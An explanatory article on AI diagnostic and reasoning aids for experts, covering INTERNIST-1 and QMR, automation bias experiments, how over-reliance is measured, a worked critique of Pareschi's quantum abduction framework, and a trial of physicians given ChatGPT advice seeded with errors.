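# AI reasoning tools for experts: showing competing explanations and avoiding over-reliance

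## Experts, competing explanations and AI assistants

AI reasoning tools for experts are programs that propose, compare or combine explanations of evidence for a specialist, who makes the final judgment. Doctors use them in diagnosis, and researchers have proposed or tried similar tools for forensic and historical work. Researchers study how a tool should present its reasoning so that experts judge better with it than without it, and how often experts accept its wrong advice.

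Acute appendicitis and Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, can both cause pain around the navel, pain in the lower right of the abdomen, and a fever, but a doctor can tell them apart by the timing. In appendicitis, the pain starts around the navel and reaches the lower right several hours later, and a fever follows within hours. A patient with Crohn's disease may have the lower-right pain and the fever for a long time before the pain around the navel starts. Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, uses this comparison to explain a weakness of INTERNIST-1, a diagnostic program of the 1970s. The program could not record the order of events, so a doctor's descriptions of the two patients would have differed in only one entry, which would have been acute abdominal pain for the patient with appendicitis and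 chronic abdominal pain for the patient with Crohn's disease.

The doctor here is using abduction, which means reasoning from observations to the hypothesis that would best explain them. *Quantum Abduction* (Pareschi, 2025) traces the idea to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who in the late 19th century set it beside deduction and induction as a basic mode of reasoning. Deduction guarantees its conclusion if the premises are true, induction generalises from particular cases, and abduction produces a conjecture about a particular case that later evidence may overturn. A doctor's differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings, is an example of abduction. Historians also use abduction, but with poorer evidence. King Ludwig II of Bavaria and his physician died together in 1886, nobody carried out a thorough autopsy, and the record gives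 some support to both suicide and murder. A surgeon who suspects appendicitis can operate to check, but historians of Ludwig's death have no comparable test, and neither do many forensic examiners.

An expert reasoning tool is software that does part of this work for a specialist. Most designers promise a "human-in-the-loop" arrangement, in which a person reviews the output and can change or reject it before it takes effect. Pareschi promises this for quantum abduction, his framework for keeping rival hypotheses under consideration and combining them. He also calls for "cognitive compatibility", meaning that the output should fit the way an expert weighs evidence so that the expert can check and use it. Automated synthesis, a machine-written account that merges several sources, opinions or hypotheses into one, makes that condition harder to meet. A fluent paragraph about the patient with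 the sore abdomen could mention both diseases but leave out the timing, and a doctor who read only that paragraph could not notice the omission.

### The Greek Oracle

The first ambitious diagnostic programs gave the expert much less to do. At the University of Pittsburgh in the 1970s, the clinician Jack Myers and the computer scientist Harry Pople tried to build a program for the whole of internal medicine rather than a small part of it. Randolph Miller joined them as a medical student. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers) describes the result. The team's first attempt searched a network of causes for a single explanation of everything wrong with the patient. According to Miller, the search never settled on an answer when the patient had two independent diseases, or when one finding was a red herring that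 no disease explained.

The team then took a more empirical approach. For each disease, they listed the findings reported in the medical literature and gave each finding two scores. Its "evoking strength", from 0 to 5, was how strongly it pointed to the disease, and its "frequency", from 1 to 5, was how often patients with the disease had it. For alcoholic hepatitis, fever scored 0 for evoking strength because it is too common to suggest the disease, and 4 for frequency because most patients with the disease have it.

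A consultation took 60 to 90 minutes. The doctor translated the case into the program's vocabulary of about 5,000 findings, typed it in, and watched while the program worked toward a diagnosis. Miller and Masarie (1990), in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, named this approach and argued against it. They wrote that early developers, including themselves, had adopted an over-ambitious model of diagnostic support, which was partly responsible for the poor acceptance of such systems. Miller's later history gives the practical reason. Few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when a case gets hard. They get stuck on a particular part of it, and having a program redo the whole case is a slow way to help.

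Their replacement, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), kept the disease profiles and turned the program into a set of tools that gave results in seconds or minutes. A doctor could enter four findings (fever, a certain heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen, a low red-cell count) and get back 135 ranked possibilities. Subacute bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining, came first, and the list also included combinations, such as rheumatoid arthritis complicated by two further conditions. The doctor could also propose a diagnosis, which QMR would criticise by listing the findings it explained, the findings it predicted but the patient lacked, and the questions worth asking next. Miller concluded that computer-assisted diagnosis should supplement the clinician's skill and never replace it.

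This testimony deserves weight because it comes from people who built both systems, but it is not a measured comparison of doctors using an oracle with doctors using a toolkit. The toolkit also rests on the assumption that a doctor who keeps control of the case will look critically at what the program returns. Research on aircraft cockpits in the same decade gave reasons to doubt this assumption.

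### Automation bias

In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how people's vigilance changes when a largely reliable computer watches the instruments for them. They called the problem automation bias, which Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, describes as using automated information as a shortcut instead of carefully seeking and weighing evidence. Skitka's *Automation*, the final report on this research to NASA, distinguishes two resulting errors. People make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the automated aid failed to flag it, and an error of commission when they follow an automated instruction without checking it or despite contradictory information.

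In Skitka's first experiment, 80 undergraduates used a simulated flight display. They had to track a moving target with a joystick while responding to 100 events, such as a gauge drifting into its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses, but it missed six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and the map were always accurate, so the students could use them to check the aid.

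Students who had the aid often did not check the gauges. On average, they missed 2.44 of the six events the aid did not announce, while students who had no aid and watched the gauges themselves missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. They estimated that about 82 per cent of the aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94 per cent, so blind faith in the aid does not explain these errors.

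A second experiment, with 144 students, tested several remedies. Adding a second crew member did not reduce either kind of error, nor did showing the word "Verify" beside every instruction or telling people in training that they must verify. Teaching them about the two errors by name reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, from 3.84 under ordinary training, but omission errors did not change. These results are a problem for anyone who relies on a human in the loop, because that arrangement often consists of little more than a second person and an instruction to check.

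Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found these errors in professional pilots as well as undergraduates. Their paper *Automation Bias* describes simulator flights by pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which screens replace most of the dials. In one scenario, pilots shut down an engine after a fire warning and later justified the decision by recalling several other signs of fire that, by Mosier's account, had never appeared. They had accepted the warning's explanation and then misremembered evidence for it. Pilots who felt more accountable for how they handled the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. This correlation relies on what pilots said about themselves, and it doesn't show whether making people accountable would make them more careful.

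Experts can make both errors when they use reasoning tools. A doctor makes the second by accepting a wrong diagnosis from the tool, and the first by considering only the tool's list of diseases when the right one is missing. The first is harder to notice because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and how to count them

When a tool gives one answer, there are four possible outcomes, because the answer is right or wrong and the expert either follows it or does not. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Older writing on automation calls these "misuse" and "disuse". Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that over-reliance and under-reliance describe behaviour, not feelings. Someone may distrust a tool and follow it anyway to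 save time, much as Skitka's students followed a machine's instructions while underrating it.

An invented example shows how the counting works. An expert decides 100 cases, each with two possible answers, first alone and then again after seeing the AI's advice. Alone, the expert gets 75 right. The AI is right in 80 cases. The final decisions fall out like this:

| | Expert's final answer matches the AI's | Expert's final answer differs |
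|---|---|---|
| AI right (80 cases) | 76, correct reliance | 4, under-reliance |
| AI wrong (20 cases) | 14, over-reliance | 6, correct self-reliance |

The same results can give different rates of over-reliance, depending on which cases are counted. Suppose an expert reviews 100 cases, the AI's advice is wrong in 20, and the expert's final answer matches the wrong advice in 14. That is 14 per cent of all cases, but 70 per cent of the cases where over-reliance was possible. Now suppose that in eight of those 14 cases the expert had already chosen the same wrong answer before seeing the advice, so the AI did not cause those errors. In the other 12 cases with wrong advice, the expert's first answer was correct, and the expert switched to the AI's answer in six, which gives a rate of 50 per cent.

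Published studies really do differ in this way. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found rival schools of measurement. When the expert's first answer, the AI's advice and the final answer are all wrong, the traditional school records over-reliance, while a school that dates from 2023 leaves the case out. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* takes the second position. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only where wrong advice changes a correct first judgment, on the ground that nobody can infer reliance when person and machine already agree. The newer school usually reports two ratios, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out in full:

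- Relative AI reliance = wrong first judgments that the person corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first judgments that met right advice.
- Relative self-reliance = correct first judgments that the person kept despite wrong advice ÷ all correct first judgments that met wrong advice.

The invented expert scores 6 ÷ 12, or 0.50, on self-reliance. If the expert's first judgment was wrong and the AI was right in 17 cases, and the expert corrected 13 of them, relative AI reliance is 13 ÷ 17, or about 0.76. Calculating either ratio requires a judgment recorded before the expert sees the AI's advice, so an experiment that shows the advice from the start cannot produce them. A percentage for over-reliance is hard to interpret without knowing its denominator.

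Did the AI help this expert? Let p be the AI's accuracy, a the expert's accuracy when the AI is right, and b the expert's accuracy when it is wrong. Then

assisted accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × b.

Here a is 76 ÷ 80, or 0.95, and b is 6 ÷ 20, or 0.30. With p at 0.80, the assisted accuracy is 0.76 + 0.06 = 0.82, above the 0.75 that the expert manages alone. If the same expert, with the same habits, used an AI that is right half the time, assisted accuracy would drop to 0.475 + 0.15 = 0.625, which is worse than working alone. Assisted and unassisted accuracy are equal when p = (0.75 − b) ÷ (a − b), or about 0.69. Two studies can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether assistance helps because one used a more accurate AI, even if the experts in both behaved identically.

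Skitka's flight experiment fits the formula closely. The aid was right on 88 of the 100 events. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 83.03 of those 88, so a is about 0.94. They responded correctly to 5.64 of the 12 events on which it failed, so b is 0.47. In total they gave 88.67 correct responses, against 83.68 for students without the aid, even though the aid led them into errors they would hardly ever have made alone.

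The formula's break-even point is a simplification because it assumes that unaided accuracy is the same whether the AI is right or wrong. In the same data, the unaided students handled nearly all of the 12 failure events correctly, but only about 82 per cent of the rest. Accounting for that difference raises the aid's break-even accuracy from about 0.77 to 0.80. An AI that fails on cases the expert finds easy therefore does more damage than one would expect from its error rate. In practice, a and b are not fixed either, since people who catch a tool in several mistakes may start to check it.

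These measures have two further limits when applied to expert reasoning tools. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, many of them on tasks unrelated to anything they knew about, so the measures have mostly recorded the behaviour of lay people. The measures also depend on advice being either right or wrong, but Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a language model's output can be partly correct. This will often be true of a tool that explains abductively. It may put the right disease third on a list of five, or name the right disease and give a bad reason for it. With such a list, a doctor can follow the tool to a wrong answer by adopting the first entry, or to the right one by reading down to the third.

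## How hybrid hypotheses and interference maps are computed

A ranked list of diseases works well when only one entry is right, but sometimes two are right together. Pareschi proposed quantum abduction in September 2025 partly for such cases. He objects that earlier programs treat hypotheses as mutually exclusive and discard them until one remains, while experts often consider several explanations at once and sometimes merge them. His framework would show the expert hybrid hypotheses, which combine parts of two or more competing hypotheses, and interference maps, which are diagrams showing how observations and hypotheses strengthen or weaken particular hypotheses.

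One short calculation, which runs on an ordinary computer, produces both the hybrid hypotheses and the interference maps. Pareschi sketches it and leaves the full mathematics for later work, so a few steps can be interpreted in more than one way.

### From sentences to weights

A fire investigator at a burnt-out warehouse might consider three hypotheses: a fault in the lights started the fire, a fault in the heater started it, or someone set it on purpose. The investigator types each hypothesis and each observation from the scene as a sentence.

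A language model turns each sentence into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings have vectors close together. Pareschi suggests using Sentence-BERT, an off-the-shelf model. The program then compares each hypothesis with each observation by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between their vectors. It multiplies the two vectors number by number, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 12 + 12 = 24, and each has length 5, so their similarity is 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96. Vectors that point the same way score 1, vectors at right angles score 0, and opposite vectors score −1. Quantum abduction uses this score to represent how well the observation fits the hypothesis.

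The program also compares each pair of hypotheses and records the result in a grid called the interference matrix. An entry is positive if the two hypotheses reinforce each other and negative if they weaken each other. Pareschi proposes that the program fill in the grid from sentence similarity, for instance with a cut-off, and let the expert correct it.

Every hypothesis has a weight, which Pareschi calls its amplitude, and each round of evidence changes the weights by this formula:

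new αᵢ = αᵢ + η × (eᵢ + Σ Iᵢₖ αₖ)

- αᵢ (alpha) is the current weight of hypothesis i. The square of the weight is the hypothesis's share, and all the shares add up to 1.
- η (eta) is the step size, which controls how far one round can move the weights.
- eᵢ is the direct fit between hypothesis i and the evidence, taken from the cosine similarities.
- Iᵢₖ is the entry in the interference matrix for hypotheses i and k.
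- Σ means that the program adds up Iᵢₖ × αₖ for every hypothesis k other than i.

The program then normalises the weights by dividing each one by the square root of the sum of their squares, so that the shares add up to 1 again.

The rounds end in what Pareschi calls "collapse". If the leading hypothesis's share passes a threshold, the program reports only that hypothesis. If several shares stay high and the hypotheses reinforce one another, the program combines them into a hybrid, which a language model writes out in prose. A deadline can also force the choice. Pareschi does not specify the threshold, the step size, or how high a hypothesis's share must be for it to enter a hybrid.

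He also gives two forms of the evidence term. In one, the change in a hypothesis's weight depends only on the observation that matches it best, and in the other it depends on the sum of its matches with all observations. The two forms can favor different hypotheses. Suppose one hypothesis matches a single observation at 0.9 and four others at 0.2 each, while another matches all five at 0.5. The first scores higher on best match (0.9 to 0.5), but the second scores higher on the sum (2.5 to 1.7). Anyone who builds the tool has to pick one form, and in some cases that choice will determine which hypothesis ranks higher.

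### The warehouse fire in numbers

Suppose the three hypotheses start with equal shares and their direct fits are 0.60 for the lights, 0.50 for the heater and 0.55 for arson. The matrix entry is +0.8 for the lights and the heater, because these two electrical hypotheses resemble each other, and −0.8 for arson paired with either of them. The step size is 0.5.

| | Lights | Heater | Arson |
|---|---|---|---|
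| Starting weight | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Direct fit | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Total interference | 0 | 0 | −0.92 |
| New weight before normalising | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| Share after normalising | 48% | 43% | 9% |
| Share if there were no interference | 35% | 31% | 33% |

Arson drops from a third to 9 per cent, although it fits the evidence better than the heater does, because its two rivals resemble each other. Each electrical hypothesis gains 0.46 from its pairing with the other and loses 0.46 from its pairing with arson, so the two amounts cancel. Arson loses 0.46 from each of its two pairings. If the matrix had −0.8 for all three pairs, arson would keep its 33 per cent.

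If the threshold is 50 per cent, no single hypothesis passes it. The lights and the heater have high shares and a positive entry in the matrix, so the program would write a hybrid in which both failed and together caused the fire. An investigator should find this odd, because either fault would have been enough to burn the warehouse down, so evidence that the lights failed is a reason to stop suspecting the heater. The two hypotheses are competing explanations, even though their descriptions share most of their words.

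Interference can produce unequal shares even without any evidence. With all three direct fits set to zero, the same matrix gives shares of 49, 49 and 2 per cent.

If a second observation has the same fits as the first, arson's share falls below 0.1 per cent. A method meant to prevent early elimination has then nearly eliminated a hypothesis that fitted better than one of the survivors. After a third such observation, arson's weight becomes negative. Because the square of a negative number is positive, arson's share rises again to about 2 per cent, and then to 5 per cent after a fourth observation, even though the formula is still lowering its weight. Setting negative weights to zero would prevent this, but the published formula has no such rule.

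Weaker interference distorts the shares less. With entries of 0.1 instead of 0.8, the shares after one round are 37, 33 and 30 per cent, and arson's share is still smaller than the heater's.

### What the quantum part contributes

The squared weights and the word "interference" come from quantum theory. When an event can happen in two ways, ordinary probability theory adds the two probabilities, while quantum theory adds two amplitudes and squares the total. Interference is the difference between that square and the sum of the separate squares. If each amplitude is 0.5, the separate squares add up to 0.5, but the square of the total is 1. If one amplitude is -0.5 instead, the separate squares still add up to 0.5, but the square of the total is 0.

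Since the early 2000s, some psychologists have used this mathematics to model human judgment, an approach called quantum cognition. They do not claim that the brain is a quantum system. In *A quantum probabilistic framework for reasoning coherence under contextual variability*, Whittle-Walls (2026) calls the mathematics a representational tool and lists the findings that it fits. One is that answers to two survey questions can change with the order of the questions. Another is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed description more probable than a broader one that includes it, such as "a bank clerk who campaigns for clean rivers" over "a bank clerk". In data from 2013 that Whittle-Walls reproduces, most respondents made this mistake across several scenarios.

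These findings lend little support to Pareschi's formula. His version involves no interference in the quantum sense, because the program or the expert fills in the interference grid, by hand or with a cut-off. Besides, quantum cognition describes how people judge, including how they misjudge. Whittle-Walls objects to calling these misjudgments errors, because judgments that look inconsistent often make sense in their social setting. That is a fair point about someone who has to answer to several audiences, but it is less help to an investigator who wants to know what caused the warehouse fire. Pareschi himself insists that only one sequence of events took place and that the tool should converge on it.

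Like human judgement, the formula is sensitive to the order of the evidence. Suppose two hypotheses start with equal shares, with no interference and a step size of 0.5. One observation fits them at 0.8 and 0.2, and another fits them at 0.2 and 0.8, so the evidence is balanced. If the program processes the observations one at a time, the hypothesis favoured by the later one ends up ahead, 54 per cent to 46. Two investigators with identical files could therefore get opposite rankings because one entered the witness statement before the laboratory report and the other entered it after. Adding up all the evidence in a single round avoids the problem, but Pareschi describes weights that change with each new observation.

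### Resemblance and support

Sentence models respond strongly to topic and weakly to negation, so they often give a sentence and its denial a high similarity. Suppose the investigator learns that the heater was unplugged all night, which all but rules it out as the cause. A sentence model will usually still place "the heater was unplugged" closer to "a fault in the heater started the fire" than to either of the other hypotheses, because both sentences are about the heater. This weakness matters for Pareschi's material, since his observations about the death of Ludwig II include both "drowning" and "Ludwig did not drown".

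Evidence against a hypothesis would lower its weight only if the cosine were negative, which is rare for two sentences about the same fire. More often, every observation raises the weight of every hypothesis, and only the size of the increase differs.

Sentence similarity sometimes reflects how well evidence supports a hypothesis. "Petrol on the floor by the loading door" is probably closer to arson than to faulty lights, because people who write about arson often mention petrol. The measure relies on what people commonly write, so it fails when a detail that resembles a hypothesis is evidence against it. "The owner's fire insurance had lapsed the day before" also sounds like arson, but a lapsed policy is a reason to doubt that the owner set the fire for the insurance money.

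The investigator needs to compare probabilities. Suppose petrol is found by the door in 60 per cent of arson fires in such warehouses and in 2 per cent of electrical ones. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another, is 30. If all three hypotheses were equally probable at first, and the third also gives the petrol a 2 per cent probability, the probability of arson is now 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.02 + 0.02), or 94 per cent. The wording of the report doesn't affect this result, but someone has to estimate the percentages, and for a strange case the estimates may be little better than guesses. Pareschi's method avoids the need for these estimates, but it replaces them with something less relevant that is easier to compute.

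Another problem is that duplicate hypotheses gain extra weight. Suppose an investigator has two hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well, at 0.5, so each has half the weight. Someone then enters one of them twice, as "someone set the fire on purpose" and "the fire was arson". The three entries start level, so the arson idea has two thirds of the weight before any evidence arrives. The matrix also makes its two entries boost each other because their wording is nearly identical. With +0.8 between them, no interference with the rival and the same step size, the arson idea ends the round with 77 per cent and its rival with 23. A language model that generates hypotheses will produce near-duplicates all the time, and the hybrid step would then offer to combine them, making a single idea look like a synthesis of two.

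The same evidence can also be counted twice. Pareschi applies the framework to an Italian murder conviction that rested on a match of nuclear DNA. One of his observations is the match, and another is the ruling by Italy's highest court that upheld the conviction and affirmed the DNA evidence. Both raise the weight of the guilt hypothesis. But the court relied on the match, so the ruling adds support only to the extent that the judges had further information or examined the match with special care.

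Some of these problems are easy to fix. A current language model can recognise that the heater being unplugged counts against the heater as the explanation, and a designer could use the model's judgment of support instead of the cosine. Experts can also remove duplicates and correct the matrix, as Pareschi intends. But the six hypotheses he lists for the murder case make 15 pairs to check, and seven observations add 42 scores for fit. Correcting all of them would mean doing most of the reasoning unaided, while skipping them would leave the expert unknowingly relying on word resemblance.

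### Whether older methods force a single winner

Pareschi sorts earlier work on abduction into logical, Bayesian and set-covering approaches, and says they all end with one surviving explanation. That claim is too strong for at least the Bayesian and set-covering approaches.

A Bayesian method gives each hypothesis a probability and revises it as evidence arrives. After the petrol evidence, the lights and the heater still have a probability of about 3 per cent each. A later discovery, such as a worker admitting to spilling petrol that afternoon, can raise those probabilities again. A user may ask a Bayesian program for only the most probable explanation, which is the use Pareschi has in mind, but the other probabilities remain available. Pareschi grants that these programs treat hypotheses as weighted alternatives, but he objects that they rank the hypotheses and select among them.

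Bayesian methods can also model how hypotheses affect each other. Leaving arson aside, suppose the lights and the heater each have an independent 1 per cent chance of a dangerous fault, and either fault is certain to burn the warehouse down. Given the fire, the probability that the heater was faulty is 0.01 ÷ 0.0199, or about 50 per cent. Once the investigator confirms a fault in the lights, that probability falls back to 1 per cent, because the lights already explain the fire. Based on this account of how fires start, the two hypotheses have a strongly negative effect on each other, whereas sentence similarity gave +0.8.

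Set covering searches for the smallest set of causes that accounts for all the findings. If one disease explains a patient's fever and rash, another explains the joint pain and cough, and no single disease explains all four, the method returns the pair. If a third disease would also explain the joint pain and cough, the method can return two pairs. Pareschi's description of minimal sets of causes already allows for more than one cause. QMR, a toolkit for doctors, was listing combinations of diseases decades ago.

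Two of his narrower complaints are stronger. Set covering prefers fewer causes, so it leaves out a real illness when other illnesses already explain its symptoms. It also depends on someone having listed what causes what. Bayesian programs usually have a similar limit, since they can only weigh the hypotheses they are given. *A Probabilistic Theory of Abductive Reasoning* (Espinosa Dice, Kaye and colleagues) describes an exception, a probabilistic method that generates hypotheses as well as comparing and selecting them. A language model could help with all of these methods by proposing explanations nobody had listed, including combined ones, and it would not need an interference matrix to do so.

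### Three meanings of "hybrid"

The word "hybrid" covers several situations in Pareschi's examples, and an investigator would handle each of them differently.

A composite cause is several things that acted together to produce one outcome. For example, a spark from the warehouse lights falls on solvent that a worker left open, and neither would have started the fire alone. Pareschi's example is Agatha Christie's *Murder on the Orient Express*, in which a detective concludes that the suspects on a train committed the murder together. To support a composite, the investigator needs evidence that the parts were connected, such as solvent residue under the light fitting. In the novel, the connection is the suspects' shared motive and interlocking alibis. Pareschi remarks that the book's clues are designed to defeat elimination, so it is a poor test, although it illustrates the idea well.

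Separate causes explain different observations. For example, the lights burned the warehouse down, but the scorch marks on the gate date from a bonfire last year. The investigator has to work out which cause explains which observation. One of Pareschi's proposals for the "Monster of Florence" murders, eight double killings between 1968 and 1985, is that a main killer's crimes inspired imitators. That would explain why witnesses saw different cars. But he records that every attack involved a .22 Beretta and the same series of ammunition, and an imitator would have had to match both. His synthesis does not assign any particular killing to an imitator, so nobody can check the proposal against the facts of a particular killing.

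Indecision means that one of two causes is the true one and the investigator cannot yet tell which. A test that would give different results under each cause can resolve it. Describing the case as a hybrid in prose is harmful here, because "the fire arose from an interplay of electrical and human factors" reads like a finding when the investigator does not know which cause is true.

Shares of 48 and 43 per cent could mean that two causes acted jointly, that each explains half of the evidence, or that the question is still open. The formula does not distinguish between these cases. A positive entry in the matrix is supposed to mean that merging two hypotheses makes sense, but when it is computed from sentence similarity, it shows only that they use similar words.

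Pareschi's geological example fits none of the three. He describes plate tectonics as a merger of Alfred Wegener's theory of drifting continents with the older view that continents stay put. But geologists kept Wegener's idea of drift, rejected the idea of fixed continents, and added the mechanism his theory lacked, which they inferred from new observations of the sea floor.

### The patient who received both treatments

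The medical case, the most persuasive in the paper, plainly shows indecision. A young man arrived at an emergency room with rapidly spreading paralysis. His doctors suspected either botulism, a poisoning by bacterial toxin, or Guillain-Barré syndrome (possibly its Miller Fisher variant), in which the immune system attacks the nerves. Doctors treat botulism with antitoxin, and Guillain-Barré with immunoglobulin (donated antibodies) or plasma exchange, which replaces the liquid part of the blood. The early results conflicted, so the team treated him for both until confirmatory tests settled the diagnosis.

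Pareschi reads this as doctors acting on a superposition, with both hypotheses active until the evidence collapses them. Ordinary expected-value reasoning reaches the same treatment in fewer steps. In an invented example, leaving either disease untreated causes 100 units of harm, and giving either treatment causes 5, whether or not the patient needs it. If the diseases are equally probable, antitoxin alone has an expected harm of 5 + 0.5 × 100 = 55, and both treatments together have an expected harm of 10.

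Giving both treatments is still the better choice when the doctors are 90 per cent sure of botulism. Antitoxin alone then has an expected loss of 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 15, compared with 10 for giving both. Giving both remains better until the probability of Guillain-Barré drops below 5 per cent. A program that collapsed to a single hypothesis at, say, 80 per cent would already be showing only botulism, so the doctors would no longer see the reason for the second treatment. When to drop a hypothesis depends on how much harm a mistake would do, which the formula does not take into account.

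Expected-value reasoning also raises the question of whether the treatments interfere with each other, which the superposition hides. Antitoxin consists of antibodies, and plasma exchange removes antibodies from the blood, so a doctor would have to consider timing or choose immunoglobulin instead of plasma exchange. This interaction between the treatments is unrelated to how the two hypotheses relate.

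No one needed to believe that the patient had both diseases. A hybrid hypothesis in the ordinary sense, botulism together with Guillain-Barré, was probably the least likely option. Pareschi adds that an AI assistant given the case followed the same strategy as the doctors. He had discussed the case in a 2023 paper on abduction with GPT-4, a general-purpose language model. The assistant's answer shows that a model could recommend hedging in this case without an interference matrix.

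### Can a combination be more probable than its parts?

A standard objection to hybrids is that "A and B" can never be more probable than A, because A holds in every situation where both hold. If a tool ranks "the lights sparked onto open solvent" above "the lights sparked", its ranking is an example of the conjunction fallacy, the same human error that quantum cognition is used to model.

But people who list hypotheses often mean something narrower by each entry. "The lights sparked" may be short for "the lights sparked and there was no solvent", and the combination of spark and solvent can easily be more probable than that. Suppose the investigator gives 45 per cent to a spark with solvent and 20 per cent to a spark without it. A spark of either kind then has a probability of 65 per cent, which is higher than the combination's, as the rule requires. The combination is still more than twice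 as probable as a spark without solvent.

Whether the reply succeeds therefore depends on how the tool words its list. Pareschi's treatment of Ludwig's death lists "suicide", "murder" and a hybrid of the two as competitors, and his formula requires their shares to add up to 1. This is coherent if "suicide" means suicide alone. If it means suicide with or without other factors, the entries overlap and the shares have no clear meaning. He does not say which he intends, and a historian could read the entry either way unless it were worded "suicide alone".

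Even a carefully worded combination needs evidence in its favour, because it requires more things to have happened and so starts out less probable. Before examining the floor, the investigator might think a spark without solvent four times as probable as a spark with it. If the burn pattern is nine times as probable when solvent is present, the odds move from 4 to 1 against the combination to 9 to 4 in its favour, which correspond to the 45 and 20 per cent above. If the pattern were only twice as probable with solvent, the odds would still be 2 to 1 against the combination.

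Pareschi's formula leaves this disadvantage out unless an expert adds it by hand, since every hypothesis can start with the same weight however much it assumes. A hybrid also combines the vocabulary of all its parts, so it tends to mention more of the evidence and will often resemble more of the observations. In his table for Ludwig, the hybrid fits nearly everything, which is unsurprising because any explanation that included enough of the others would do well on that measure.

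### What the expert would see

Pareschi leaves the decision to experts, who would enter hypotheses and observations, look at an interference map with arrows between them, and read a combined explanation in plain language. He says the display should have "cognitive compatibility" and present hybrids and maps in a way that enhances human sense-making.

He never defines the phrase. The natural reading is a display that experts can check, but it could also mean a display that experts find comfortable, and a display can be comfortable without being easy to check. A smooth paragraph about electrical and human factors is very comfortable to read, but a grid showing that the lights and the heater were scored at +0.8 because the two sentences look alike is far more useful, though less pleasant, to an investigator deciding whether to believe the result.

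The September 2025 paper reports no user tests, and its case studies include no similarity scores or calculations with the update formula. Pareschi filled in tables showing which hypotheses fit which observations, and for the murder case he wrote a sample of what an assistant "might generate". The examples therefore show how he would reason with the framework in mind on cases he chose.

Pareschi presents the framework as more faithful to human reasoning than its predecessors and as an aid to people's reasoning. The first claim needs evidence that the framework predicts what experts do, including their mistakes, and the second needs evidence that investigators who use it get closer to the truth than those who don't.

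No one appears to have tested the framework with examiners, doctors or historians. A simple trial could use closed cases with known answers, some with a composite cause and some with a single one. Experts would record a judgment before seeing any output. Half of them would then get the hybrid and the map, and the other half would get a plain list of the same hypotheses with the evidence for and against each. The single-cause cases would matter most because the hybrid is wrong in them, so researchers could count how many experts abandon a correct first answer to adopt it.

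## Experiments that put errors into the AI's advice

Researchers have already run simpler versions of that trial, using tools that give a single recommendation or label instead of hybrids and maps. They choose cases with known answers, make some of the AI's advice wrong on purpose, and count how often experts follow the wrong advice. This is hard to measure in ordinary practice because a good tool is seldom wrong and a clinic may never find out which recommendations were mistaken.

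Researchers also need a comparison to tell which errors the advice caused. Some show a second group of experts correct advice on the same cases, and others also ask each expert to judge without advice.

### Trained doctors and a flawed ChatGPT

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, run from June to August 2025. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, which are short written patient cases. They could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, alongside their usual reference sources. Half of the physicians got ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors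 into three of the six recommendations. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 per cent of the physicians in both groups chose to consult the recommendations.

The trial's public registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), sets out the scoring. For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, picked the likeliest, and proposed up to three next steps. Each plausible diagnosis earned one point, and the other answers earned one point if partly right and two if fully right. A doctor who adopted ChatGPT's wrong diagnosis could therefore still earn points for listing the right one second. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

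Doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent on average, and doctors whose advice contained errors scored 73.3 per cent. On the top diagnosis alone, the figures were 90.5 and 76.1 per cent.

The raw gap in the main score is 11.6 points, but Qazi and colleagues report an adjusted gap of 14.0, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. An adjusted gap is a statistical model's estimate of the gap if the groups were alike in other respects that affect the score. The larger adjusted gap suggests that the group with flawed advice had some advantage that hid part of the harm. As an invented example, suppose experienced doctors score 12 points higher than novices and make up 60 per cent of the flawed-advice group but only 40 per cent of the other. This would raise the flawed-advice group's average by 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 points relative to the other group's, which is the difference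 between 11.6 and 14.0. Random assignment can easily produce an imbalance of that size when each group has only 22 doctors.

Both gaps are averages over six cases, but only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the adjusted gap on the flawed cases was about 28 points. If, in addition, the errors harmed only the 70 per cent of doctors who consulted ChatGPT, the gap among those doctors was about 40 points. Both estimates are rough because a doctor who noticed one error may have started to distrust good advice too, which would spread the loss over all six cases.

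Every doctor had access to ChatGPT, so the trial measures the effect of the errors, not whether the doctors would have done better without the tool. All of them had also taken the 20-hour course, which did not fully protect them from the errors but may still have helped.

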